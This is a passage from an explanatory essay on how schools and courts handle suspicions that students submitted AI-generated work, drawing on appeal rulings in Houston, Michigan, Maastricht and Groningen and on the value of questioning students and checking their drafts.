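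Students face a similar problem, though they can usually appeal. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F for allegedly AI-generated work. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) describes a student who could not sue under the pseudonym Jane Doe and so had to use their real name to contest the accusation in court.

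### A reason to ask questions

A mismatch in skill can justify a closer look even when it can't justify a punishment. Suppose a teacher's suspicion is 40% likely to be right, as in the example with one machine-made portrait in ten. The teacher can get evidence that the essay doesn't contain by asking the student to explain it. Assume, for illustration, that 10% of students who wrote their own essays explain them badly, and that 70% of students who didn't write theirs explain them badly. A bad explanation would then raise the chance that the student didn't write the essay from 40% to about 82%, and a good one would lower it to about 18%.

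Maastricht University (2026) published an appeal decision in which a skill mismatch was part of the evidence. A law student's written English was far better than her spoken English, and the detection software Turnitin gave a 100% likelihood of AI use. She answered that the interviews were stressful, that she had plenty of time to choose her words when writing, and that she had used a dictionary. The appeals board held that the software's score alone could not settle the matter. It accepted that stress can affect speech and that people can forget exact phrases after a month, but it did not accept that this was why she couldn't explain the central concepts of her own paper, and she lost the appeal.

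The student's explanation of her English was reasonable, and a board that had relied on the language gap alone might have punished an honest second-language writer. Her difficulty with the concepts was stronger evidence because people who have worked out an argument usually remember it, whatever language they speak best. Even so, some honest students will do badly when questioned, so the interview can produce false positives too.

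Earlier versions of a work can clear its author as well as incriminate them. On 12 August 2026, the Dutch Council of State ruled in favour of the Groningen student whose bibliography ChatGPT had garbled, according to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026). The student had an earlier bibliography without invented references. The university had also treated three references in the main text as invented because they were missing from the final list. Erasmus Magazine reports that the judge searched online and found a suitable source for each. The court requires proof of fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and it held that the student's explanation should have led the university to make that search itself.

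A Maastricht student lost a related case after blaming her faulty references on poor notes, an unreliable internet connection and dyslexia. The court looked for the errors in the notes she submitted and couldn't find them. Her explanation was possible in general, but if it had been true, the errors should have appeared in her notes.

Drafts are not conclusive either. Several companies now sell software that records an author's typing and revisions, but a person can type out AI text word by word or use a program that imitates typing, as Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told WIRED. An honest author may also lack a complete record because the work passed through several documents and voice notes. Missing drafts therefore count less against a person than consistent drafts count in their favour.

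Asking is useful only if the person who asks will accept a good answer, and Moran's moderators wouldn't look at the files. Asking in private also does much less harm than asking in public, where the accusation spreads before the accused can reply. Sometimes nobody needs to decide who made a mistake. The Council of State told the Groningen programme that a careless bibliography should lead to a lower mark from the lecturer rather than a punishment for fraud. An invented reference is a fault in a thesis whether the student or ChatGPT put it there, so a lecturer can lower the mark without accusing anyone.
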